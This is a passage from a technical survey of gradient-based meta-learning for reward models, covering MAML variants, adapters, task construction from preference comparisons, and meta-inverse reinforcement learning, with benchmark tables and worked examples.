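| First-order gradients for the first 50 epochs | 92.3% |
| Outer step size that shrinks during training | 93.03% |
| Separate normalisation for each inner step | 95.35% |
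| Learned step size for each layer and step | 95.77% |
| All changes together | 97.65% |

The fix for instability barely changes accuracy, while learned step sizes alone recover most of the lost accuracy. Antoniou and colleagues could not reproduce the published 95.8% for MAML in the top row, and they note that others had the same trouble. Full MAML's six-point lead over Reptile and the first-order version on this test may therefore be partly due to a lucky configuration.

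Only some of this carries over to language models. They normally have skip connections, and they don't need the normalisation fix because they normalise each token separately instead of across a batch. Learned step sizes do carry over, and they add very few parameters. A model with 32 layers and five inner steps would need 160 step sizes.

### Adapting only some of the weights

In 2017, Finn and colleagues remarked that if a network's internal features suited many tasks, changing mainly the top layer might be enough to adapt it. *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (Raghu, Raghu and colleagues, 2019) tested whether this happens in MAML, with the inner loop merely recombining good features that meta-training has already produced, or whether the inner loop substantially changes the features themselves.

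"Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?" reports experiments on a network meta-trained on MiniImagenet with ordinary MAML. Freezing all four convolutional layers during adaptation to new tasks, so that only the last layer could adapt, reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 46.3% with one image per class and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five. The paper also compares each layer's activations before and after adaptation, on a scale where 1 means identical. The convolutional layers scored above 0.9 and the last layer below 0.5. This pattern was already present a third of the way through training.

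This led them to ANIL, short for "almost no inner loop". It adapts only the last layer, both in meta-training and on new tasks, and the outer loop trains everything else. Each training round ran 1.7 times as fast as MAML's, and adaptation to a new task was 4.1 times as fast. On MiniImagenet, ANIL matched MAML's accuracy with one image per class and was 1.6 points behind with five. On the cheetah robot's direction task, ANIL's average reward was 363 and MAML's was 170, but the gap is due more to their low MAML result than to ANIL, since Finn and colleagues had reported 293 for MAML after a single step.

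Even the last layer was unnecessary on new tasks. When Raghu and colleagues removed it and labelled each image by the similarity of its features to those of the support images, accuracy was 48.0% with one image per class. They used the same rule to compare features from different kinds of training. Features from MAML scored 48.4%, those from an ordinary classifier of all 64 training classes 39.7%, random features 32.9%, and features from joint training on the pooled tasks 26.5%. So the inner loop mattered during meta-training, even though it barely changed the features afterwards. The comparison is a little unfair to joint training, because the same output stood for a dog in one task and an aeroplane in the next, so the pooled labels contradicted one another.

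Some evidence suggests that feature reuse is a product of these benchmarks rather than a strength of MAML. The new tasks in MiniImagenet come from the same collection of photographs as the old ones. *Meta-ticket* (2022) cites work by Oh and colleagues on BOIL, which does the opposite of ANIL by adapting the body of the network and keeping the last layer fixed. BOIL did better than both MAML and ANIL when the new tasks came from a different dataset.

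In a reward model, it is easy to see what adapting the last layer can achieve. The reward is w · f(x), where f(x) is the vector of features that the network computes for response x and w holds the last layer's weights. Let d be the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. One gradient step on the Bradley–Terry loss gives

w′ = w + ασ(−w · d)d

The update raises the reward of any new response whose features point in the direction of d. But if none of the features encodes bullet points, this model can't learn from any number of comparisons that a user hates them.

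A different small set of weights to adapt is a vector that goes into the network as an extra input. Finn and colleagues had little success with this on the cheetah, but Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Context Adaptation via Meta-Learning*, made it work with a method called CAVIA. The context vector c always starts at zero, and the inner loop changes nothing else:

c′ = −α∇S(c), evaluated at c = 0

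The outer loop then trains the shared weights θ to lower the query loss with c′ as input. Zintgraf and colleagues argue that the fixed start is important because, when the inner step is too large, the outer loop can shrink the weights that connect c to the rest of the network. In their tests, CAVIA worked with a much wider range of step sizes than MAML.

On sine waves that differed in height and shift, CAVIA had a mean squared error of 0.84 with one context number and 0.21 with two. Two numbers define such a wave, and using more context numbers helped very little. MAML's error was 0.33, or 0.23 when it also received extra inputs. On the cheetah tasks, CAVIA did better than MAML after one step while adapting 50 numbers instead of more than 10,000, but MAML caught up on the speed task after three steps.

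Adapting few weights also makes it safer to use a large network. When Zintgraf and colleagues doubled the number of filters in MAML's network, its one-image accuracy on MiniImagenet fell from 48.1% to 44.7%. CAVIA's accuracy rose from 47.2% with 32 filters to 51.8% with 512. Without second derivatives, the 512-filter version lost about two points, which is modest given that its shared weights must be trained to make the inner step useful.

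The accuracies on MiniImagenet put the variants side by side:

| Method | One image per class | Five images per class |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | 48.70% | 63.11% |
| Reptile | 49.97% | 65.99% |
| Implicit MAML, gradient descent | 48.96% | – |
| Meta-SGD | 50.47% | 64.03% |
| MAML++ | 52.15% | 68.32% |
| ANIL | 46.7% | 61.5% |
| CAVIA, 512 filters | 51.82% | 65.85% |

CAVIA's network was much larger than the others, and the MAML++ figures come from an ensemble of three models saved during training. Even so, the one-image accuracies are within six points of one another, whereas MAML beat fine-tuning by 20 points. Computing requirements and ease of training are usually better reasons to choose a variant than accuracy.

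### When several rewards fit the same comparisons

Suppose a user compares five pairs of answers and picks the shorter one each time. In every pair, only the longer answer has bullet points. A reward for brevity and a penalty for bullet points both fit these choices perfectly, but they rank a short answer with bullet points and a long one without them in opposite orders.

Better training can't remove this ambiguity. Five comparisons have only 32 possible patterns of answers, so with 1,000 candidate reward functions, each pattern that occurs fits at least 31 of them on average. The same ambiguity appears in the last-layer update, where each gradient step adds a combination of the five difference vectors to w. If there are 4,096 features, the comparisons can change w in at most five independent directions, and w keeps its initial values in the remaining directions, of which there are at least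 4,091.

In statistical terms, the initialisation is part of a prior, an assumption about people's rewards made before seeing any of their comparisons. Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018) show in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* that MAML can be understood as inference in a hierarchical Bayesian model. In the simplest such model, each person's weights φ come from a normal distribution centred on θ, and the person's comparisons depend on φ. Meta-training estimates θ from many people's comparisons. Adaptation looks for the most probable φ given one person's comparisons, which means minimising S(φ) + (λ/2)‖φ − θ‖². This is the same expression as in implicit MAML, and a large λ corresponds to assuming that people differ little.

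Ordinary MAML has no λ, but stopping after a few steps has a similar effect. For a loss with curvature h, one gradient step of size α leaves a fraction 1 − αh of the distance to the task's best weight, and the penalised minimum leaves a fraction λ/(λ + h). The two are equal when λ = 1/α − h. With a step size of 0.25 and a curvature of 1, one step corresponds to λ = 3, and five steps to λ = 0.31. Choosing the number of inner steps therefore partly means choosing how far a new person's taste may lie from the average.

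This reading explains what MAML does, but adaptation still produces a single model, which will score either the short bulleted answer or the long plain one clearly higher. To show the uncertainty, we need several adapted models that all fit the comparisons. In 2018, Finn, Xu and Levine proposed sampling these models from a learned distribution. *Bayesian Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2018) instead describes adapting a group of networks together. Each network is updated to fit the support set, while a repelling term stops the networks from all converging on the same parameters.

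The "chaser" is the group after adaptation to the support set. The "leader" is the same group after further steps on held-out data, so it reflects more data than the chaser. The outer loop changes the initial group to reduce the distance between the two, holding the leader fixed.

With five reward models adapted in this way, some might reward brevity and others the absence of bullets. Their average probability for the awkward pair would be close to 0.5, which correctly reflects the uncertainty, and their disagreement would suggest asking the user about that pair next. However, how well the spread measures uncertainty depends on the training population. If everyone in the training data who liked short answers also disliked bullets, the models will probably all make the same wrong prediction about a user who doesn't fit that pattern.

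### Adapters for large language models

Nearly all the experiments so far used networks with fewer than a million weights, while language models have billions. To fine-tune these models with fewer resources, researchers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes (W + BA)x. *Meta-Learning at Scale for Large Language Models via Low-Rank Amortized Bayesian Meta-Learning* (2025) gives the number of trainable weights as the rank times the sum of W's height and width. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, that is 131,072 weights instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8%. The paper combines these adapters with a Bayesian approach that treats each task's weights as uncertain.

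An adapter normally starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so that it changes nothing at first. Let G be the gradient of the support loss with respect to the full matrix W. The gradient for B is then GAᵀ, and the gradient for A is zero because B is zero. After one inner step, the layer's weights have changed by

BA = −αGAᵀA

The matrix A therefore determines which parts of the gradient get through and how strongly. In ordinary fine-tuning this selection is random, but meta-training can choose an A that lets through the changes that distinguish one person from another and blocks the rest. A and B correspond to the weights u and v in the earlier reward model.

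The first-order approximation suits this arrangement. For one small inner step from B = 0, the outer gradient for A has two terms, which are equal on average when the support and query examples come from the same task. The first-order version keeps only one of them, so it moves A in the right direction at half the speed, and a larger outer step size can compensate. This no longer holds exactly with larger inner steps or a longer inner loop.

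*Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) uses MAML-style training to make one gradient step on a passage affect a language model's answers as if the passage were in its prompt. It tries two ways of saving memory with adapters. In one, both loops train the same adapter, so meta-training looks for a good adapter to start from. In the other, the outer loop trains an adapter but the inner step can change all the weights, which tests whether a simple change to the model is enough to make it adaptable. The training objective also includes an ordinary language-modelling loss, which seems sensible for a language model because MAML alone doesn't optimise the initialisation's performance before adaptation.

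The same combination is also used in other kinds of large models. *How Meta-Learning Shapes LoRA Adapter Geometry in Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026) adds rank-16 adapters to a frozen speech model and compares ordinary training with a first-order relative of MAML designed to generalise to new domains.

With adapters, storing a copy of the adapted weights for every task takes little memory. But full MAML still has to differentiate through the inner steps, which requires storing or recomputing the whole language model's activations at each step. PERK, the adapter method from 2025, therefore keeps only the last few steps. Reptile and first-order MAML do not differentiate through the inner steps at all, so they are the easiest variants to run on adapters. Implicit MAML also avoids storing the steps, but it needs a nearly converged inner loop and several Hessian products for each task, which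 takes a lot of computation when every product requires passes through billions of weights.

Freezing the language model and adapting only the last layer takes the least compute for a reward model. Ten comparisons involve at most twenty responses. The language model processes each response once, the computer stores the twenty feature vectors, and the inner loop becomes a small logistic regression with, say, 4,096 weights. This leaves enough compute for second derivatives, learned step sizes and even a group of adapted models. But meta-training can no longer improve the features unless the outer loop also trains an adapter inside the language model, and then every round needs a forward and backward pass through the whole network.

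## How a set of reward functions becomes training tasks

MAML assumes that a collection of tasks already exists, but for reward models, researchers have to build one. They decide how the tasks differ, which behaviours to compare, who judges them, and how to divide the judgements into support and query sets. Meta-training can only prepare a model for the kinds of differences between tasks that the collection contains.

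### What varies and what stays fixed

Hejna and Sadigh keep a robot's possible states and actions the same in every task but change the reward function and sometimes the physics. In one of their simplest problems, a point has to reach a hidden position in a square, and the reward is the negative of its distance from that position. Sixteen positions give sixteen training tasks. For a running robot, the target speed varies instead. They train on ten speeds between 0.25 and 2.75 metres per second and test on a held-out speed of 1.5.

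Objects can vary as well. *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ratner et al., 2019) uses a game world in which each task has three objects, one to reach and two to avoid. Choosing three objects from a set of 100 gives 161,700 combinations, or 485,100 tasks if the choice of goal also counts. For language models, *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li et al., 2026) treats each person as a task, and *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (Lin, Son et al., 2026) treats each language as one.

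The model can learn in advance whatever the tasks share. For the moving point, the initialisation can already contain the rule that reward falls with distance from a goal, so the support set only has to supply the goal's two coordinates. If the input includes the goal, however, the model doesn't need the comparisons and may learn to ignore them, a failure called memorisation. Hejna and Sadigh therefore remove the goal from the robot's observations.

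The tasks' rewards should also resemble one another. *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of 50 kinds of task for a simulated robot arm, builds every reward from the same few components, such as reaching and grasping, and keeps it between 0 and 10. Yu and colleagues argue that different formulas would hide what the tasks have in common, and that unequal scales would make training favour tasks with larger rewards. The scale doesn't matter if the model learns only which of two clips has the higher total reward, because multiplying a task's rewards by ten doesn't change which clip that is.

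### Many variations or many kinds

Yu and colleagues argue that a training collection needs two kinds of variation between tasks, which they call parametric and non-parametric. Parametric variation can be described by a few numbers, such as the position of a puck that a robot must reach for. The difference between reaching for a puck and opening a window is non-parametric because no such numbers describe it.

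Parametric variations are easy to generate, since a computer can sample any number of object positions. But a robot that has practised only one kind of task is unlikely to learn another kind quickly. If a collection has many kinds of task but no variations, so that the door always stands in one place and the drawer in another, the model can identify the task from the location alone. Moving the objects prevents this and also makes the kinds overlap, because from some starting positions, closing a drawer looks nearly the same as pushing a block.

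A large number of tasks can therefore be misleading. Hejna and Sadigh's collection for the robot arm has 250 reward functions, made up of 25 variations of each of ten kinds of task. A model can learn how goals move around from all 250, but it has only ten examples of how one kind of task differs from another. *Meta-World+* (2025) finds that methods for adapting policies do better on variations of a single kind of task than on new kinds after training on 10 or 45 others. Adaptation should be easier for reward models because they don't have to explore an environment, but they too can learn only from the kinds of task in their training data.

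It is less clear whether people differ in degree or in kind. If they differ only in how much weight they give to a few shared qualities, then a few numbers can describe each person's preferences. Cai and colleagues assume this and model each person's reward as a weighted sum of shared base rewards. Two base rewards did slightly better than one, and adding more brought no noticeable gain. This may be because tastes are simple, or because a few comparisons per person are too few to reveal finer differences.

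### Where the judgements come from

If the old tasks' reward functions are known, a program can label the comparisons instead of a person. Hejna and Sadigh cut recordings of the robot arm into clips of 25 time steps, add up the known rewards in each clip, and mark the clip with the higher total in each pair as preferred. They make 6,000 comparisons for each of the 250 reward functions, or 1.5 million in all. The new task's reward function isn't known, so a person has to label its comparisons.

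The known reward has to differ between clips for this to work. The standard reward for the moving point would have been zero over much of the square, so many pairs of clips would have tied. Hejna and Sadigh replaced it with the distance to the goal, which differs between almost any two positions.

Labels made in this way contain no mistakes. *B-Pref* (2021) argues that an ideal judge is unrealistic and defines artificial judges with human failings. *RIME* (2024) sets out similar rules:

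| Artificial judge | How it labels two clips |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Prefers the clip with the higher total reward |
| Stochastic | Chooses partly at random |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of each clip |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the totals are close |
| Skip | Gives no answer if both totals are low |
| Mistake | Reverses the correct answer with a fixed probability |

The myopic judge multiplies each reward by a discount factor once for every step that remains in the clip. With a factor of 0.9 and 25 steps, the first step counts 8% as much as the last. This bias matters more than random mistakes in one respect, because random mistakes tend to cancel out as comparisons accumulate, while a judge who always overlooks the beginning makes the same error every time.

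Sometimes the old tasks' policies are available but their rewards are not. Hejna and Sadigh suggest labelling behaviour from the policy trained for a task as preferred over behaviour from other tasks' policies, though they did not use this method in their experiments. Every comparison would include a competent attempt, so the reward model would never be trained to rank two failures, which are mostly what a new policy produces at first.

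Demonstrations are another source. Xu and colleagues assume that the probability of a demonstrator taking a particular path is

P(path) = e^R(path) / Z

where R is the path's total reward and Z is the sum of e^R over all possible paths. If only two paths existed, this would be the Bradley–Terry model. A demonstration therefore works like a choice from a very large set, so it can carry more information than a single comparison. In return, somebody has to be able to perform the task, and the computer has to work out what behaviour the current reward would produce before it can take a gradient step.

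Collecting human comparisons involves a trade-off between the number of people and the number of judgements per person. Cai and colleagues use data from 1,287 people in PRISM, who average six conversations each, and from 40 people in a collection of Reddit post summaries, who each labelled about 3,750 pairs. They reserve half of the people for testing, so the Reddit experiments have 20 training tasks.

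In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to judge pairs of responses on behalf of invented users, generating more than a million comparisons. The model received a description of the user along with the two responses. It judged each pair twice, once in each order, and the researchers discarded the pair if the verdict changed.

The descriptions were often too vague to settle a comparison. If one didn't mention diet, the judge might prefer vegan recipes in one pair and a steakhouse in the next. In such cases, Singh and colleagues had a language model pick an answer at random and add a detail to the description that justified it. They then relabelled that user's comparisons. To test the effect, they repeated judgements and measured how much the answers varied. The average entropy fell from 0.64 to 0.13 nats. For a judge with a fixed tendency, that is a change from a split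 of about two to one to one of about 97 to 3, and few real people are that consistent.

### Choosing behaviour worth comparing

The model learns little about a task from comparing two clips that show the same failure. For each robot-arm task, Hejna and Sadigh therefore record 15 attempts by a policy that performs it correctly, 25 by policies for other variations of the same kind of task, 10 by a policy for a different kind of task, and 2 of random movement. They add noise to the actions of the trained policies and then pair clips at random.

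If all attempts are equally long, 28% of the pairs compare the correct policy with one that pursues a different goal of the same kind. These pairs are valuable because both policies handle the object competently, so they differ mostly in where they move it. Only 2% of the pairs compare the correct policy with random movement. Those are easy to judge, but the model would mainly learn from them that skilled movement is better than random movement.

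Random movement is enough for simpler problems. The moving point wanders over the square, so nearly every pair of clips differs in distance from the goal. A robot arm moving at random rarely pushes a block anywhere useful, so for block pushing Hejna and Sadigh again record trained policies, including policies trained for other target positions. For the running robot, they use recordings made while policies were learning, which include both clumsy and competent running.

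The usual problem with language models is that their responses are too similar. Singh and colleagues generated ten responses to each of 100 prompts and measured their similarity on a scale where 1 means the same. Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of words more random, from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the average only from 0.96 to 0.94. Asking the model to list different viewpoints and then write an answer from each lowered it to 0.78, and also using several models lowered it to 0.71. For a question about learning to cook, one answer might recommend videos and another a cooking class. A reader's choice between those two reveals more about the reader than a choice between two paraphrases, which is mostly chance.

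The pairs in meta-training should also resemble the pairs that new people will judge, which is hard to arrange. Hejna and Sadigh drew the meta-training pairs at random, but for a new task they chose many pairs on which three reward models disagreed. Such pairs are informative in theory, but the two clips often looked identical to people. Hejna and Sadigh therefore let people skip these pairs and chose more of the others at random. If they had kept asking only about the pairs that were hardest to judge, people's answers would probably have been less reliable than any of the labels used in meta-training.

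### Opposed preferences over the same pairs

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of two users, one who prefers a formal answer to a casual one and one who prefers the reverse. In joint training their labels cancel out because the model treats them as answers to the same question. MAML puts each user's comparisons in a separate task, so the labels no longer contradict each other.

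Suppose a reward model has a single weight, w, and the reward is w times some feature of the answer, such as its formality. Half of the users always prefer more of the feature, half always prefer less, and the two answers in each pair differ by 1 in that feature. Joint training gives w = 0, so the model predicts a probability of 0.5 for either answer for every user. If 70% of users preferred more, the model would instead predict a probability of 0.7 for the answer with more of the feature, which ranks the answers correctly for the majority and incorrectly for everyone else.

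Suppose a new user chooses the answer with more of the feature. At w = 0, the slope of the loss on this comparison is −0.5, so one gradient step of size 2 raises w to 1. The model then gives a probability of σ(1) = 0.73 that the user will choose the answer with more of the feature in the next pair. If the user had first chosen the answer with less of it, w would have fallen to −1, and the model would have given a probability of 0.73 to the answer with less.

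Joint training also ends at w = 0, so one could take the same step from there. But joint training doesn't control how strongly the network represents the feature. Suppose an earlier layer multiplies the feature by 2. The slope is then −1, the step moves w to 2, and the difference in reward on the next pair is 2 × 2 = 4, which gives a probability of 0.98. This scale has the same effect as the weight u in the earlier example with short and long answers, and the outer loop can adjust it in the same way.

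This works because a user's answer to one pair predicts the same user's answer to another. Singh and colleagues check how often their invented users disagree and generate new data if the rate is too high, so that the users have enough in common for the model to transfer what it learns. But the rate can be the same whether or not there is anything to transfer. In the one-feature example, two users picked at random disagree on half of all pairs, on average. They would also disagree on half if all users answered by tossing a coin, but then no number of comparisons would help predict a user's other answers.

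Methods without an inner loop also need comparisons grouped by user, and they need each user's tastes to carry over from one comparison to the next. For example, *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) describes a second network that infers a hidden variable from several comparisons by one user. The reward model then receives this variable as an extra input.

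### Clean labels and noisy people

In the one-feature example, stronger adaptation gives a lower loss as long as nobody makes mistakes in the comparisons. After one comparison, the loss on the next is 0.31 when the feature is scaled to 1 and 0.02 when it is scaled to 2. The outer loop would therefore choose a scale of 2 over 1, and an even larger scale over 2.

Suppose that a new user's answer is wrong a quarter of the time. To see whether the model has learned the user's real taste, flip the support label with probability 0.25 and keep the query label clean. The adapted model now points in the wrong direction a quarter of the time, and its expected loss is

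scale 1: 0.75 × 0.313 + 0.25 × 1.313 = 0.56

scale 2: 0.75 × 0.018 + 0.25 × 4.018 = 1.02

Without any adaptation, the loss is 0.69. Adapting to the comparison still lowers the loss at scale 1, but raises it at scale 2, because the model then assigns 98% probability to a label that is 75% reliable. Meta-training on clean artificial labels can therefore make a model adapt too strongly to noisy human labels.

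Accuracy would not reveal the problem, because the adapted model ranks the next pair correctly 75% of the time at either scale and only its confidence differs. Cai and colleagues, for example, judge reward models by how often the preferred response receives the higher score. That is a sensible measure of ranking, but it doesn't measure whether the score differences are too large, which affects how strongly a policy trained on those scores optimizes for reward.

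A simple remedy is to flip some support labels during meta-training, at about the rate at which people make mistakes. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the loss is lowest when one comparison produces a reward difference of ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10, which corresponds to a scale of 1.05. The query labels should stay clean if the aim is to learn what people want rather than to predict their next answers, including their mistakes.

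Hejna and Sadigh meta-trained on perfect labels and then tested the model with four people, who each made 48 comparisons on a task with a simulated arm. Performance held up until fewer than 75% of the answers were correct. Random mistakes partly cancel out over 48 comparisons, so this test is much easier than one with a single comparison. Their stopping rule may also have contributed to the decline, because they train the adapted model until it reproduces 95% of a person's answers. If a quarter of those answers are wrong, the model must fit at least four fifths of the mistakes to reach 95%.

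### Dividing the comparisons

Researchers hold out whole tasks to test adaptation to new people or goals, and they split each training task into a support set and a query set. Cai and colleagues put 10% of a person's training comparisons in the support set and 90% in the query set. With 100 comparisons per person, the inner loop trains on ten, and the other 90 give a fairly precise measure of how well the adapted model performs.

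Lin and colleagues draw the two sets independently from the same pool. This is harmless with 16,000 comparisons per language, because the same comparison will seldom appear in both. It would be a mistake with a person who has made only ten comparisons, because two independent draws of five would share two or three on average, and the model could lower its query loss by memorising them.

Separate comparisons can also share material that a model could memorise, such as the same response or clips from the same recording. Xu and colleagues test for memorisation by rearranging the objects after the model has adapted. A model that has learned only the demonstrator's route, and not which object is the goal, will fail in the new layout.

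The support set in meta-training should be about as large as the one that will be available later. Suppose again that a user's answers are 75% reliable. Each answer in favour of more of the feature should add 1.10 to the reward difference, and each answer against should subtract 1.10. A six-to-four majority therefore justifies a difference of 2.2, or a probability of 90%, while a 30-to-20 majority justifies 11, or near certainty. But training normally averages the loss over the support set, so one gradient step is the same size in both cases. A model meta-trained on sets of 50 will predict near certainty from a six-to-four majority, and one meta-trained on sets of ten will predict too small a difference from 50 answers. Adding up the losses instead of averaging them removes the mismatch in this example, but the correction won't be as exact for a network with many weights and several inner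 steps.

The number of comparisons used for adaptation often differs between meta-training and later use. In Cai and colleagues' Reddit experiments, the support sets contain 10 or 15 comparisons during meta-training, but new users supply 50. Lin and colleagues meta-train their reward models on two or four comparisons per language at a time, then adapt them on 100 or more. Hejna and Sadigh meta-train with support sets of 32, but their human judges make 36 to 100 comparisons in total, in batches of six to ten. The model returns to its initialisation and adapts again after each batch, so it uses far fewer than 32 comparisons at first and more than 32 by the end.

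Evidence on how this affects accuracy comes mainly from image recognition. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Number of Shots in Few-Shot Learning* (2019) found that prototypical networks, which classify by similarity, become less accurate when the number of examples changes between meta-training and use. It also notes that designers usually can't know this number beforehand. *Curriculum Meta-Learning for Few-shot Classification* (2021) recommends starting with large support sets, which make the tasks easier, and shrinking them to the final size. If new tasks will have five examples per class, a four-stage schedule uses 20, 15, 10 and then 5, with half of all training steps in the last stage. This schedule still assumes one final size, so if people might make anything from one comparison to a hundred, it would probably be better to vary the size of the support set throughout meta-training.

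## Learning rewards from a few demonstrations

Researchers were meta-learning rewards by 2017, five years before Hejna and Sadigh did so from comparisons. Most of this early work learned them from demonstrations, in which a person or an expert policy performs the task.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. Imitation learning, a simpler option, trains a policy to copy the demonstrated actions. But a reward remains useful when those actions no longer work, for example after someone moves the furniture.

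Behaviour alone never determines the reward. *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Habryka, 2018) points out that a reward of zero everywhere makes any demonstration optimal, because every action is then equally good. Plausible rewards can be just as hard to tell apart. If a person walks to a table with a lamp on it, the goal may be the table or the lamp, and more demonstrations in the same room won't show which.

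The maximum-entropy model from the previous section, P(path) = e^R(path) / Z, at least excludes the zero reward, which would make all paths equally likely. Suppose ten paths are possible and the demonstrator takes one of them nine times out of ten. If the other nine paths have equal rewards, the model fits best when the favoured path's reward is 4.4 higher than theirs. Arora, Banerjee and Doshi (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL*, explain that the model is the most random distribution over paths that matches the demonstrations' average features, such as the number of steps on grass.

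The loss for a demonstration is −log P(path), or log Z − R(path). Its gradient with respect to the reward of one place is

expected visits under the current reward − visits in the demonstration

Gradient descent therefore raises the reward of places the demonstrator visits more often than the model predicts, and lowers the reward of places visited less often. Computing the expected visits requires a planner, an algorithm that works out how someone with the current reward would behave. Planning is feasible when there are finitely many places and the effect of every action is known, but the planner has to run again after each change to the reward.

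### MAML with a planner in the inner loop

Xu and colleagues used this loss in both loops of MAML and called the method MandRIL. In their game world, the reward model is a network that takes in a picture of the map and outputs a reward for each of 400 grid cells. Given a few demonstrations, the inner step works as follows:

1. The network computes the reward of every cell with its current weights.
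2. The planner calculates how often a demonstrator with those rewards would visit each cell.
3. The software subtracts the demonstrated visits, backpropagates the difference through the network, and takes a gradient step on the weights.

The outer loop repeats the calculation with the adapted network and other demonstrations of the same task.

The planner complicates the outer gradient because changing the initialisation changes the rewards, which change the expected visits and therefore the inner step. The factor (I − αH) from ordinary MAML still applies, but H now has two parts. One comes from the curvature of the network. The other, J C Jᵀ, comes from how the planner's expected visits change with the rewards. J holds the derivatives of the cells' rewards with respect to the weights, and C holds the derivatives of the expected visits with respect to the rewards.

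Xu and colleagues show that C is the covariance of visits over all the paths possible under the current reward. Suppose there are only two routes, left and right, with equal rewards. Each has a probability of 0.5, the variance of visits to the left route is 0.25, and the covariance between the routes is −0.25. Raising the left route's reward by 0.1 therefore raises its probability by about 0.025 and lowers the right route's by the same amount. If the left route already had a probability of 0.99, the same change would add only 0.001. But the paper's main formula includes only the variances, so it omits the effect of one cell's reward on visits to other cells.

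### How many demonstrations MandRIL needs

In the game world, the reward is −8 for hitting an object that should be avoided, −2 for a step on grass and −1 for a step on dirt. Xu and colleagues rearranged the objects and then measured how much true reward a policy lost by following the learned reward.

"Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning" compares MandRIL with three other starting points for the same network: random weights, joint training on all the tasks, and pretraining on a single task. It also tests two networks that take the demonstrations as input and keep their weights fixed.

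MandRIL did well even with fewer than ten demonstrations, while the other methods overfitted. The networks that took demonstrations as input learned the layout they had seen but failed when the objects moved. Starting from random weights was the strongest alternative and caught up with MandRIL at about 20 demonstrations. Joint training gave a worse starting point than random weights, probably because the same object can be the goal in one task and an obstacle in another. MandRIL also outperformed the other methods on objects that had not appeared in meta-training.

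The second environment was a simulated house seen from inside. The agent either had to go to an object or room, or had to pick something up and carry it elsewhere. There were 1,004 training tasks, and each new task came with five demonstrations. The success rates were:

| Starting point | Known houses, navigation | Known houses, carrying | New houses, navigation | New houses, carrying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
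| Joint training | 83.7% | 37.3% | 89.7% | 38.3% |
| Random weights | 87.9% | 42.4% | 89.9% | 48.1% |
| MandRIL | 90.7% | 52.3% | 91.0% | 56.3% |
| MandRIL before adaptation | 35.3% | 6.0% | 34.6% | 4.3% |

MandRIL gained eight to ten percentage points over starting from random weights on the carrying tasks, but only one to three on navigation. Random weights do surprisingly well here because the planner needs a reward for every position in the house, so even a single task trains the network on about 2,258 images on average. Imitation learning did not have this advantage, and its overall success rate was 4.3% in known houses and 9.4% in new ones.

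MandRIL's reported overall success rates, 77.3% in known houses and 82.6% in new ones, look too high. With the mix of tasks implied by the other methods' results, they would be about 72% and 80%. Random weights reached 65.4% and 76.5%, so MandRIL's overall lead is probably about half as large as reported.

### Gleave and Habryka's two experiments

Gleave and Habryka worked on the same problem at the same time. Their first method has no inner loop. Each task has its own reward weights θᵢ, and its loss is

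−log P(demonstrations) + (λ/2)‖θᵢ − θ̄‖²

where θ̄ is the average of all the tasks' weights. The penalty resembles the one in implicit MAML, but it pulls the weights towards a plain average instead of an initialisation trained for adaptation. Li and Burdick (2017), in *Meta Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Reward Sharing for Human Motion Analysis*, had already tied each task's reward to a baseline reward shared by all of one demonstrator's tasks. This made the learned rewards more accurate in simulated path planning. For patients with spinal cord injuries who leaned in directions given by a physician, however, the correlation between the learned and ideal rewards ranged from −0.39 to 0.50.

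Gleave and Habryka tested their method on a 9-by-9 grid containing dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver. One demonstrator liked silver, one liked gold, and one liked both. The algorithm received 1,000 demonstrations from each of two demonstrators and between 1 and 100 from the third. It found a nearly optimal policy for the third in all five runs after two demonstrations. Learning from the third demonstrator alone took at least 50 demonstrations, even in the best run. Joint training worked for the demonstrator who liked both metals, but never earned a positive total reward for either of the others.

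The strength of the penalty, λ, mattered most when there were few demonstrations. Results then varied more from run to run with λ = 0.01 or λ = 1 than with λ = 0.1, but after 20 demonstrations all three values gave nearly optimal policies. The test was easier than Xu and colleagues' game world in one respect, because the grid never changed. The other demonstrators had already shown where the lava was, so the new demonstrations only had to show the value of the gold and silver cells.

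A penalty on weights is less suitable for neural networks, where a small change to one weight can alter the reward greatly and a large change to another can have little effect. For networks, Gleave and Habryka combined Reptile with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. That method replaces the planner with a policy that trains alongside the reward, so it works with continuous movements and needs only a simulator. A classifier learns to tell the demonstrator's actions from the policy's, using the formula

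D = e^f / (e^f + π)

where f is the learned reward of an action and π is the probability that the policy takes it. Training the classifier therefore trains the reward, and several such steps on one task make up Reptile's inner loop.

One experiment tested meta-learning with Reptile on a simulated car in a valley with a flag on each side. One flag was worth 100 points and the other −100. When the correct flag was always on the same side, learning from a single task was already nearly optimal, so meta-learning had almost nothing to improve. In a harder version, the correct flag had a fixed colour but changed sides at random. Single-task learning was then unreliable even with 100 demonstrations, and meta-learning failed too. Reptile can't find a good initialisation unless its inner loop, which learns each task, makes consistent progress. The experiment therefore revealed a fault in the inner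 loop but didn't show whether meta-learning helps.

Gleave and Habryka suspected that the adversarial method could not handle demonstrators who sometimes go left and sometimes go right. They found that a new policy usually failed to learn from the finished reward, even when the policy trained alongside it had succeeded.

### Encoding the task in a latent variable

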